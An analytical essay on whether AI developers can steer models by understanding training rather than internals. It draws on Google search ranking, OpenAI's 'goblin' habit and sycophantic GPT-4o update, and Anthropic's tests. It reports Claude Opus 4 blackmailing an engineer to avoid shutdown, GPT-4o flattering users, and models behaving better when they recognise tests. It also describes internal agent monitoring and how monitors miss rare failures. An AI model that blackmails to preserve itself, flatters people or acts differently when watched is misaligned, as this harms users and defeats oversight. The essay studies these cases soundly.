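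Some of his engineers expected deep learning to overtake Google's own methods. They discussed what would happen then in *Thought for the holidays* (Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman, 2023), an email exchange from the winter of 2018–19 that became a trial exhibit. Eric Lehman thought it nearly certain that within five years, and possibly within six months, a deep model would judge the relevance of web pages better than the algorithms Google had accumulated over 20 years. One reply said the engineers valued being able to make narrow changes to their handmade systems with predictable results, anticipate errors, work on the system at scale and avoid depending too heavily on metrics. The first two are forms of function understanding. The engineers worried about losing these advantages, and the reply suggested looking for ways to give them to deep models.

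Six years later, Google engineers still handcrafted almost every ranking signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). A signal is a number that helps determine where a page ranks, such as a measure of how often people click on it. Google fits most signals to data with a regression, a simple statistical formula, but engineers can plot each curve, read it and move its thresholds. Kim said Google works this way so that it knows what to fix when something breaks. He thought Microsoft's search engine was harder to repair because it relied more on machine learning.

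Nayak demonstrated what this makes possible. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), he searched for the name of an expert witness and opened an internal debugging tool. It listed the ten results with their scores on each top-level signal, and it could compare any two of them signal by signal. Each top-level signal T combines more basic "raw" signals r in a simple way:

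T = w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + …

Doubling r₁ therefore always adds w₁ log 2 to T, whatever the page is about and whatever its other signals are.

The tool is less informative when a signal comes from a deep network, because the score doesn't show how the network reached it. Google has tried to reduce this problem by splitting DeepRank's output into components that resemble Google's traditional signals. Kim, who had founded the page quality team 17 years earlier, said he knew little about the details of that work.

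Haahr and Mueller could therefore both have been right. Google's engineers knew how the parts of the ranking fitted together and could trace a result to a signal, but they couldn't necessarily explain the value RankBrain had contributed. This account comes from Google, which had a reason to emphasize the skill in its handmade curves because it was resisting demands to share data with competitors. Its lawyers were on both calls. Nayak also said that Google was rethinking search from the ground up and giving language models a larger role. If it does, its engineers may find results harder to trace.

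### OpenAI's goblins

A chatbot's owner can't fall back on handmade signals, because a learned function produces the whole answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company tracked down one odd habit in its chatbot.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's answers and asked colleagues to check those too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit was still fairly rare, and OpenAI didn't consider it alarming.

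Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later. This time the analysts compared different groups of users. At the time, ChatGPT offered several personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", came with hidden instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other response. This suggested that the Nerdy instructions were responsible, but a third of the mentions came from conversations without them.

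The analysts suspected training because the habit had grown from one release to the next. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward for sounding nerdy stood out because, in 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score answers with either word higher.

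OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To find out whether the habit had spread, the analysts counted creature words at successive points in training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose in nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to answers written without the instructions, and suggested that later training could have reinforced it, because some of a model's own answers become training examples. If those answers contain "goblin", the next round of training makes the word more common, and the model then writes more examples that contain it. A search of the example data for GPT-5.5 found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". It also led the analysts to "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

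OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to talk about them.

| Step | What OpenAI relied on |
|---|---|
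| Noticing the habit and counting the words | Observed behaviour |
| Tracing most mentions to the Nerdy personality | Observed behaviour |
| Suspecting the training for personalities | Both: mentions rose between releases, and engineers knew what they had trained |
| Finding the reward that favoured creatures | Process knowledge: records of answers and their scores |
| Checking whether the habit had spread | Observed behaviour at successive points in training |
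| Explaining how it could grow | Process knowledge: model answers go back into the training data |
| Removing the reward and filtering the data | Process knowledge |

Knowing how the model was made helped OpenAI diagnose the problem, but it had not helped anyone predict it. The company had designed the reward, chosen where to apply it and decided to reuse the model's answers, but nobody had asked whether the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. It is hard to blame them, since even researchers who set out to forecast the side effects of training do so poorly. Although the engineers knew what the reward was for, they had to study it by experiment, much as they studied the model, comparing scores to find out which answers it rated highly.

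None of the steps involved looking inside the model. OpenAI explained where the habit came from, but not which internal calculations made GPT-5.4 choose the word. Its explanation of the spread is less certain than its discovery of the reward, because some other change during training could have raised both rates together. The clearest test would be to repeat the training with only that reward removed, but OpenAI's post doesn't describe doing this. The company's fix changed the reward and the data together, so it didn't isolate the reward's effect.

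The case was also easy in one respect. Once someone had thought of the word, a computer could count it.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had known before the release.

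OpenAI knew quite a lot about the training. Engineers had tested several changes separately, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial. They then combined the changes in one model, which generally scored well on standard sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to random groups of users. The small group who got the new version seemed to like it.

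The only warning came from experienced staff who spend time talking with the model before a release. Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. Researchers at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before release measured it. Managers had to weigh the staff's vague unease against good numbers, and they decided to release the model. Two days after the release was complete, they could see from early use that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version the next day.

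OpenAI's early explanation is that the changes were harmful in combination. It believes they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. Changes can each pass a test on their own but cause harm together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.3 points more than a flattering one. Adding a reward that favours the flattering answer by 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.1, and adding instead a reward that favours the flattering answer by 0.15 leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.15. If engineers add both, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, and training starts to make flattery more common.

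Ten candidate changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, too many for a company to test at full scale, so its engineers have to judge which changes might interact. That judgement is process understanding, and OpenAI's wasn't good enough here. OpenAI's account is also tentative, because the company describes what it believes and doesn't report in the post that it retrained the model without each change in turn.

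The A/B test had a weakness that a larger sample would not have fixed. Among other things, it measured thumbs ratings and which answers users preferred, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. If users reward flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the test. The testers who felt uneasy were instead judging the model by how they thought it ought to behave.

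OpenAI responded by promising tests for sycophancy and treating behaviour problems as possible reasons to stop a release, even when the numbers look good. It also acknowledged that it can't predict every issue and that real use helps reveal the subtler ones.

### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

Anthropic had the opposite problem with its Claude 4 models. Its tests revealed blackmail, but its researchers didn't know where the behaviour came from. In one fictional scenario, the model learns from a company's email that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Models from other developers sometimes did the same.

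The company's first main hypothesis was that later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Its second was that the behaviour came from the original training on a vast body of text and that later training had failed to suppress it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account, splits the first hypothesis in two. The fault might have been in the training meant to make Claude behave well, or have spread from training meant for other purposes, such as making it more capable.

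The hypotheses require different repairs. A company that rewards blackmail needs to find and remove the reward, while one that has failed to discourage it needs to add something. Anthropic's engineers had designed and could inspect all these stages of training, but they still needed experiments to tell which hypothesis was right.

The researchers ran a scaled-down version of the later training on a smaller model, concentrating on the data about good behaviour. Misaligned behaviour became slightly less common and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if this training had been rewarding blackmail. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the later training had attached good behaviour to the character "Claude", and that the model relied on expectations about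 AI that it had learned earlier when it was playing someone else. Almost all of the training in good behaviour was ordinary chat, while the blackmail scenario asked the model to act on its own with tools such as email.

Kutasov's group then tried to change those older expectations by training a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

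These experiments support the second hypothesis, but more strongly against some rivals than others. The reinforcement learning in the main comparison used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so the comparison is good evidence that this kind of training wasn't the cause, but much weaker evidence about the training that made Claude better at coding and other work. The success of the stories doesn't establish the cause either, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

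Anthropic was bolder in public. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes a post on X in which the company said it believed the original cause was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model had "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. The direct test would have been to remove the science fiction and train the model again from the start, but nobody did this, and it would have been extremely expensive.

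The researchers relied even more on trial and error to find a fix. The obvious method was to show the model about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios very similar to the test. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers used answers in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They then wrote a different dataset, in which a user has an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. With only 3 million tokens, it worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. If Claude didn't rewrite its draft advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate rose to 19%.

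Kutasov and colleagues call it surprising that the first dataset did so little. An engineer who understood the process well would have predicted this. They say that trying many versions of a dataset is one of the most important parts of the work, and that they don't fully understand why documents about Claude's principles work better than the same material in the form of a chat. They have hypotheses, but they accept that these gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings.

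Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. It also reports that Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on scenarios like those in the test, still misbehaved in very different situations more often than Opus 4.5, which it trained with the newer methods. The company now knows something about how the results of the two kinds of training will differ, which is a practical understanding of the training process.

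Anthropic also understands some of what its models have learned. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release using natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal numbers into readable text. But in the blackmail case, the evidence about the cause came from changing the training or the scenario and counting what the model did.

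### What X published and what it kept

Google's account came out of a lawsuit, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to put in theirs. Publishing a system seems to let outsiders judge it for themselves. On 20 January 2026, X released the code for its "For You" feed. Ten days earlier, X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish the new algorithm and to do so again every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In May, X added the small trained ranker that anyone can run.

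X calls that ranker a "mini" version. It has two transformer layers and represents each item with 256 numbers. A larger model orders posts for X's users, and someone who studies the mini version can't assume that the larger one behaves the same way. Even the 100 BERT models with the same design, starting point and examples differed widely in how they handled word order.

X's documentation for the May release, found in a public copy of the repository, lists 15 actions the model predicts, from liking a post to reporting it, but doesn't give the multipliers that X applies to them in the final score. Those multipliers determine whether a post that draws many replies and a few blocks will rise or fall. The documentation also doesn't describe the training data, so an outsider can't retrain the model without part of it and see what changes.

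Twitter's 2023 release had different gaps. It included the multipliers, but CSMaP noted that it lacked the trained model's weights, the data and some key parameters. Neither release contained everything an outsider would need to reproduce the feed.

The code is still useful for some questions. When X's model scores a batch of posts, the architecture prevents each candidate from drawing on the others, so for a given user, the predicted chance of a like on one post doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch. This is true for every input and every set of weights, so it applies to the production model too if X uses the same design there. Engineers can build a few guarantees of this kind into a learned function before training begins. However, a later step does compare posts, because it lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

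X's engineers have the pieces that outsiders lack, but they still have to run experiments to find out what the model does. They could not learn how the feed changes its readers' politics even from a perfect copy of the ranker, and researchers have had to measure that effect in people.

### Trial and measurement

Most of the knowledge in these cases came from trying something and measuring the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the industry's ordinary progress in the same way: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". For a product with millions of users, the usual method is the A/B test.

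Its great strength is that it requires no theory of the model. Suppose that a company assigns 100,000 users at random to an old version of a chatbot and 100,000 to a new one. In the old group, 5.0% give a thumbs-up on a certain day, and in the new group 5.3% do. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 × 2/100,000) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points. The observed difference is three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Since the groups differed only in the version they received, the company can conclude that the new version caused the increase. It can do this without knowing how either version works.

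Companies rely on such tests because their employees can't reliably predict the results. Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, and his co-authors have long argued that even experienced teams are poor judges of which ideas will help, and that many promising ideas fail in testing.

This knowledge is narrow. The test doesn't show why people liked the new version, so it gives little guidance about the next change. It also covers only what the company decided to measure, and it is poor at detecting rare harms. If 1 user in 10,000 came to harm with the old version and 2 in 10,000 with the new one, the company would expect about 10 cases in one group of 100,000 and 20 in the other. Chance could fairly easily produce that gap, and the company would also need a way to find out that the harm had occurred.

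Google's engineers had similar doubts about their metrics. In the emails about deep learning, one was fairly sure that NavBoost, a signal based on users' clicks, did more to increase clicks than the rest of the ranking put together. But Nayak said the company avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor measure of whether a search went well. People also click on the first result partly because it is first. An early signal ignored this and would have kept pages at the top because they were already there, so an engineer corrected it for position.

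The engineer could make that correction because they understood how people read a page of results. An A/B test can show that clicks went up, but someone has to know enough about users to doubt that more clicks are better.

### Training that nobody has read

Even a model's owners know less about its training than they seem to. OpenAI had GPT-5.5's example data and found the goblins in it by searching for the word. That works when someone knows what to search for, but it would not have worked for the insecure code that made GPT-4o praise Nazis, because the examples contained no praise of Nazis. A person who read one example a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 125,000 in a year, and a model's original training text is far larger than that. So when engineers say they know what is in the data, they usually mean that they know where it came from, which filters they applied and what a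 sample looked like.

The recipes are also partly a record of what happened to work. Kutasov and colleagues can list the steps that produced their dataset of ethical advice and describe the effect of leaving some of them out. Another company could follow the same steps, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that its model might respond differently, and that details of Anthropic's own systems may matter in ways they haven't documented.

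Engineers used to write the training code themselves. Lillicrap and Kording could call the recipe well understood partly because it was short and people had written it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 80% covers the company's whole codebase, so the share for training code may differ.

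People can understand code that no person wrote if they review it carefully. Anthropic expected human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened. The company has added Claude as an automated reviewer. A retrospective check found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website before they reached users. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is clearly useful. But when Claude reviews its own code, engineers can learn that the code passed without learning how it works.

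One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single comment that the company chose to publish, so we can't tell from it how common the feeling is.

Research is moving in the same direction. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed all the experiments. The method they found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A company can therefore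 end up with a method that works in one setting without anyone on its staff having worked out why it works there or why it stops working in another.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work entirely on its own in any area. Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The company acknowledged that the trend could make its systems harder for people to understand or control.

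AI can also restore some of the knowledge that its owners are losing. Codex helped OpenAI find the reward that caused the goblins. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. The company estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. With such help, someone can diagnose a fault in code she has never read. Foreseeing the fault would be harder, because she would first have to think to ask about it.

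Anthropic monitors what its agents do. In August, it had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The monitoring is meant to catch dangerous actions. There is no obvious reason it would flag a harmless-looking change to the training data, of the kind that taught a model to talk about goblins.

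## Whether steering a model requires understanding its function

OpenAI addressed the goblin habit and Anthropic addressed the blackmail by changing the training, without tracing either behavior to calculations inside the model. If this approach works in general, a model's owner may not need to understand the learned function at all. A thought experiment can separate understanding the training from understanding what the model learned more completely than any real company could.

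### Two owners

Two hypothetical companies, Archive and Anatomy, each run a chatbot. Archive has a complete record of its training, including the data, code, rewards, random seeds and results of thousands of earlier runs. It can train new models and ask them anything, but its staff cannot see any model's weights or intermediate numbers. This restriction includes new models because Archive could otherwise repeat the original run and inspect the copy. Anatomy has lost all its training records, but it has the weights and a full account of what they compute, in a form its engineers can use. No real company has such an account of a commercial chatbot.

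| Task | Archive | Anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the average error of a larger model | Yes, from earlier runs | No |
| Predict answers to a new kind of question | Only roughly, from similar questions | Yes |
| Repair one bad habit | Change the training, then test everything again | Change the part responsible |
| Add a missing ability | Yes, with suitable data | Only if a short rule is enough |
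| Prevent the same fault in the next model | Often, after finding its cause | No, but it can find the fault before release if it can explain the new model too |
| Rule out a hidden trigger | No | Yes |

Suppose both chatbots start mentioning goblins. Anatomy finds the part of the calculation that favours the word, turns it down and can say in advance what else will change. Archive finds the reward that favours the word, removes it and trains again. The new model may differ in other ways too, so Archive has to repeat its old tests. But Archive has also learned something it can apply to future models. If Anatomy's next model has the same habit, the company still won't know which part of the training caused it.

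Anatomy would find it harder to fix a chatbot that couldn't speak Welsh. Knowing exactly why a model lacks an ability doesn't give the model that ability, and there is no short rule for Welsh that Anatomy's engineers could write into the weights. They would have to train the model on Welsh, and they have no records of how to do that.

Archive is therefore better than Anatomy at making models but worse at vouching for them. Real companies are much more like Archive, so it matters a lot whether Archive knows enough.

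### Steering as breeders do

The best reason to think people can steer a model without understanding its function is that they bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding how those organisms worked. Robert Bakewell, a farmer in eighteenth-century Leicestershire, bred sheep that fattened quickly. He chose the parents, looked at the lambs and chose again. He also hired out his rams, which let him see how their offspring did on other farms. Bakewell knew nothing about genes. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, 71 years after Bakewell's death, and biologists largely ignored it until 1900.

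The owner of a model can work in the same way, by varying the training, measuring the results, keeping the best version and repeating. None of this requires the owner to explain the function the model has learned.

Breeders in the twentieth century even made their predictions numerical:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is a number between 0 and 1 that the breeder can estimate from an earlier generation. For example, if the average fleece in a flock weighs 4 kg, and the breeder breeds only from sheep whose fleeces average 5 kg and gets offspring whose fleeces average 4.4 kg, then h² is 0.4/1 = 0.4. If he next breeds from animals that exceed the new average by 0.5 kg, he can expect a further gain of about 0.2 kg. He can predict the effect of this change in the process without knowing any of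 the genes involved, much as researchers use a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss.

### Hayek's gardener

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a general defence of acting on this kind of knowledge. In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), he objected that discussions of scientific method relied almost entirely on classical physics, whose procedures might not suit every field. He distinguished between explaining the principle on which something works and explaining a particular case in detail. To predict a particular event, a scientist needs both a theory of which circumstances matter and information about those circumstances. Someone with only the theory can still predict the general character of the result, which Hayek called a pattern prediction.

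Hayek's best illustration, in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), was Darwin's theory of natural selection, which describes a general pattern whose details nobody can fill in. His Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974), gives a more everyday example. Someone who knows the rules of various ball games can watch one and soon recognize which it is and what kinds of moves to expect. She can't calculate who will win, because that depends on the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment. Hayek considered her predictions scientific because they can still be wrong. For example, if she expects a football match and a player picks up the ball and runs off with it, she has misidentified the game.

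The lecture was about governments that tried to control unemployment by managing total spending. Hayek thought they lacked the knowledge to do this, because prices and wages depend on facts scattered among millions of people. He wanted them to stop trying to shape the result as a craftsman would, and instead provide the right conditions for growth, as a gardener does. Gardeners also learn by trying things. Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* quotes Hayek's view that practical improvement means experimenting on some part of a society "without a full comprehension of the structure of the whole".

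This describes Archive fairly well. Its engineers choose the data and the rewards, but nobody designs how the function develops. They can predict that a reward for playfulness will produce more playful answers, even if they can't predict side effects like the goblins.

Hayek's reason for modesty doesn't apply so easily to models, though. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on his method, distinguishes two obstacles to exact prediction. The data problem is a lack of facts to put into a theory, and the theory problem is a gap in the theory itself. Hayek emphasized the data problem and thought that anyone with all the facts could easily get a prediction from a computer. A model's owner has all the facts about its insides, and a computer can turn them into an exact output for any input she chooses. But she lacks a theory that would tell her which inputs to worry about. Hayek thought that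 no one could ever collect the facts about an economy, but his argument gives no comparable reason to think that a theory of the network is out of reach. It shows at most that she can act sensibly while she lacks one.

A gardener also gives up control over details. Hayek recommended this for a society, where he thought it dangerous to give anyone the power to settle the details for other people. But the owner of a chatbot has to control some details. If her company has promised that the chatbot will never help anyone make a nerve agent, a prediction about its general character isn't enough.

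### Failures too rare to test for

Bakewell's method of selective breeding works only if the breeder can measure the result, but a chatbot's most serious failures may be too rare for any practical test to find.

Suppose that a company tests its chatbot 10,000 times for some dangerous kind of answer and never sees one. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^10,000 ≈ e^(−10,000p)

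This equals 5% when 10,000p is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. But if the chatbot gives a billion responses a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day.

The true number could be zero, but the tests can't establish that. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the company would need 3 billion trials without a failure, as many responses as the chatbot gives in three days. The calculation is also generous, because it assumes that the test questions resemble what users will ask and that someone recognizes every failure. People who want the dangerous answer rephrase the question until something works, rather than asking at random.

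Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even billions of trials without bad behavior could be misleading.

Breeders have had trouble with hidden faults too. In the 1980s, dairy farmers in many countries used semen from a bull named Carlin-M Ivanhoe Bell because his daughters gave a lot of milk. Bell carried one copy of a faulty gene. A calf with two copies has a malformed spine and dies before birth or soon after. Daughters whose mothers didn't carry the faulty gene had at most one copy and were healthy, so no measurement of their health or milk would have revealed it. Affected calves appeared later, when Bell's descendants were bred with one another. Danish veterinarians described the malformation in 2001, and geneticists later found the mutation.

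Breeders had raised milk yields for decades without knowing what any gene did, but knowing where Bell's defect was helped a great deal when they wanted to remove it and leave everything else alone. About half of his sons and daughters had not inherited the defect, so avoiding all his descendants would have excluded many animals that didn't carry it. A DNA test let breeders find the carriers and keep the rest of the family, with its good milk.

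### Results that come late or not at all

Some results are hard to measure even when they are common. Hayek complained that people in the social sciences often treat something as important because it happens to be measurable. A company can count thumbs-ups every hour, but it will find it much harder to learn whether its chatbot has made people worse at judging their own work.

Other harms are slow to appear. Suppose a chatbot's effect on how well children write takes three years to show, and the company replaces its model every three months. By the time the first results arrive, the children will have used 12 models, and the company won't know which of them caused the harm. It could run a controlled trial with one fixed model, but the results would be about a model it stopped using years ago.

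The method also works only if the owner can recover from its mistakes. Bakewell could keep a disappointing lamb out of his breeding stock and choose different parents the next year, but a company can't withdraw a recipe for a pathogen once someone has copied it, or recall weights that outsiders have downloaded.

### Releasing slowly and undoing mistakes

A defender of process understanding can reply that owners don't have to rely on pre-release tests, because they can release a model in stages, watch what it does and restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

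Staged release makes rare failures easier to find. Suppose a company's chatbot fails once in a million responses. In 10,000 tests, the company has only a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If it then releases the chatbot to 1% of its users, the chatbot produces 10 million responses a day and fails about 10 times. Even if the company notices only one failure in ten, it will still learn of the problem within a day or two, before a full release could cause 1,000 failures a day.

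Monitoring can also help by stopping bad answers before anyone sees them. Rollback works well when the owner notices a problem quickly, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. The company still had the old weights, so it could replace the new ones without understanding them.

Together these measures probably make Archive's position good enough for most of what a chatbot does. But in a staged release, the company learns about failures by letting a small number of them happen. Ten rude answers a day are acceptable if they reveal a fault, but ten working weapon designs would be a disaster. No reasonable trial period is long enough to reveal a harm that takes years to appear. Monitoring has the same difficulty with rare failures as the model. If a monitor catches 99% of 300,000 dangerous answers, 3,000 still get through, and a monitor that is itself a learned function may miss a class of answers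 that nobody thought to test. Rolling back the model doesn't undo what people have already done with its answers.

### Acting before the error

Conant and Ashby (1970) describe this limitation more generally in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. They distinguish two ways of keeping something steady. In error control, the regulator responds to the error itself. For example, a centre in a cow's brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after its blood has cooled. In cause control, the regulator responds to whatever would otherwise produce the error. When icy air hits the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and start the heating early, so the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior because it can never remove all the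 variation in the outcome.

Testing a model, releasing it and rolling it back is error control. To prevent the first failure, an owner has to know something about its causes. Understanding the model's function could provide that knowledge by showing which inputs lead to the failure. A better understanding of the training process could sometimes provide it too. For example, if engineers could reliably forecast that a dataset would make a model deceptive, they could leave that dataset out of training.

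Conant and Ashby's title makes a much bolder claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This seems to imply that an owner can't control a chatbot without a model of how it works, which would settle the question against Archive.

The theorem is about a regulator that responds to events in a system. Each combination of an event and a response produces an outcome z. Regulation succeeds to the extent that it reduces the entropy of the outcomes:

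H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always gives the same response to the same event.

Their proof is short. Suppose a regulator faces the same event repeatedly and sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A, sometimes one that leads to B. Overall, A has a probability of 0.7 and B of 0.3, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the regulator chooses the first response more often, so that the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits, so the original regulator was not the best possible. The best one must get the same outcome every time a given event occurs. If several responses would produce that outcome, always using the same one makes the regulator simpler.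 The regulator then follows a rule that assigns one response to each event.

Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system, a much weaker sense of "model" than most readers of their title would expect. They admit that definitions of the word vary so much that an author might seem able to make almost any such title true by choosing the right one. They also accept that some equally successful regulators aren't models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

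A chatbot that refuses every request shows how little the theorem requires. If the events are users' requests and the outcome is whether the chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the outcome is always "no", so its entropy is zero. The chatbot's rule assigns "refuse" to every request, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of its users, although it contains no information about them. A chatbot that always gave a dangerous answer would also have zero entropy, because entropy measures whether outcomes vary, not whether they are good. Conant and Ashby also describe a definition of success that requires the outcome to be in a set of good ones, but they don't use it in the theorem.

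For a model's owner, then, the theorem supports little more than acting consistently. A consistent rule could include "If creature words become more common, look for a reward that favours them", and Archive could write that without unsealing its weights. Conant and Ashby say that the required model may simply develop as the regulator improves.

John Wentworth made a similar objection in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a result closer to the original title. His regulator has to summarize its observations of a system before it learns which of many goals to pursue. If the possible goals are varied enough, the best summary has to preserve everything the observations reveal about the system's state. This sounds more like a model in the ordinary sense. It also suggests that Archive would struggle with a fault nobody has imagined, since it only lists remedies for familiar ones.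 But even Wentworth's theorem is about what a regulator knows of a system's state, and it doesn't prove that an owner has to know how a network's internal steps produce its answers.

### Someone to answer for the system

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven respond to a debate about weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but it wasn't clear what this would involve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be able to understand what it can do and how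 it might affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for what the system does.

The idea of tracing comes from philosophical work on moral responsibility. A very drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone. People hold him responsible anyway, because they can trace the accident to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

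The condition doesn't require anyone to understand the system's internal workings. A police dog's handler can know what the dog is capable of, and when it is likely to bite, without knowing any neuroscience. Similarly, an engineer at Archive might meet the condition for a chatbot that suggests recipes. The condition would be harder to meet for a chatbot that answers chemistry questions, if her tests show only that it gives dangerous answers no more than 300,000 times a day. She would know that it may have faults she hasn't found, and that may be enough for others to blame her if she releases it, as they blame the driver. But she would still understand little about what the chatbot could do.

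Large companies face a further difficulty because the person who designed a reward, the tester who felt uneasy and the manager who approved the release may be different people, each knowing something the others don't. Their combined knowledge might be enough, but the tracing condition requires a person who is in a position to understand the system. To meet it, a company has to give someone access to all of that knowledge, and probably the authority to act on it.

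Even so, the tracing condition concerns responsibility, and a company could fail it and still steer its model successfully. Bakewell's sheep would have fattened just as quickly if nobody had been willing to take responsibility for them. The condition gives the public a reason to object to a system that nobody understands well enough, even if it has worked well so far.

Tracking may require more knowledge of the function than tracing does. The skin-cancer detector that relied on surgical ink appeared to respond to signs of disease, as its designers wanted. An engineer would have tested for reliance on ink only if she already suspected it, whereas someone with a full account of the function would see that reliance without suspecting it first.

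### What each kind of understanding can steer

Understanding how a model is trained is enough to steer behaviour that is common and easy to recognize, and where mistakes do little harm. Examples are a chatbot's tone, the length of its answers and its average accuracy. An owner who guesses wrong about any of these will soon notice and can try something else. Using this understanding is also the only practical way to add most new abilities.

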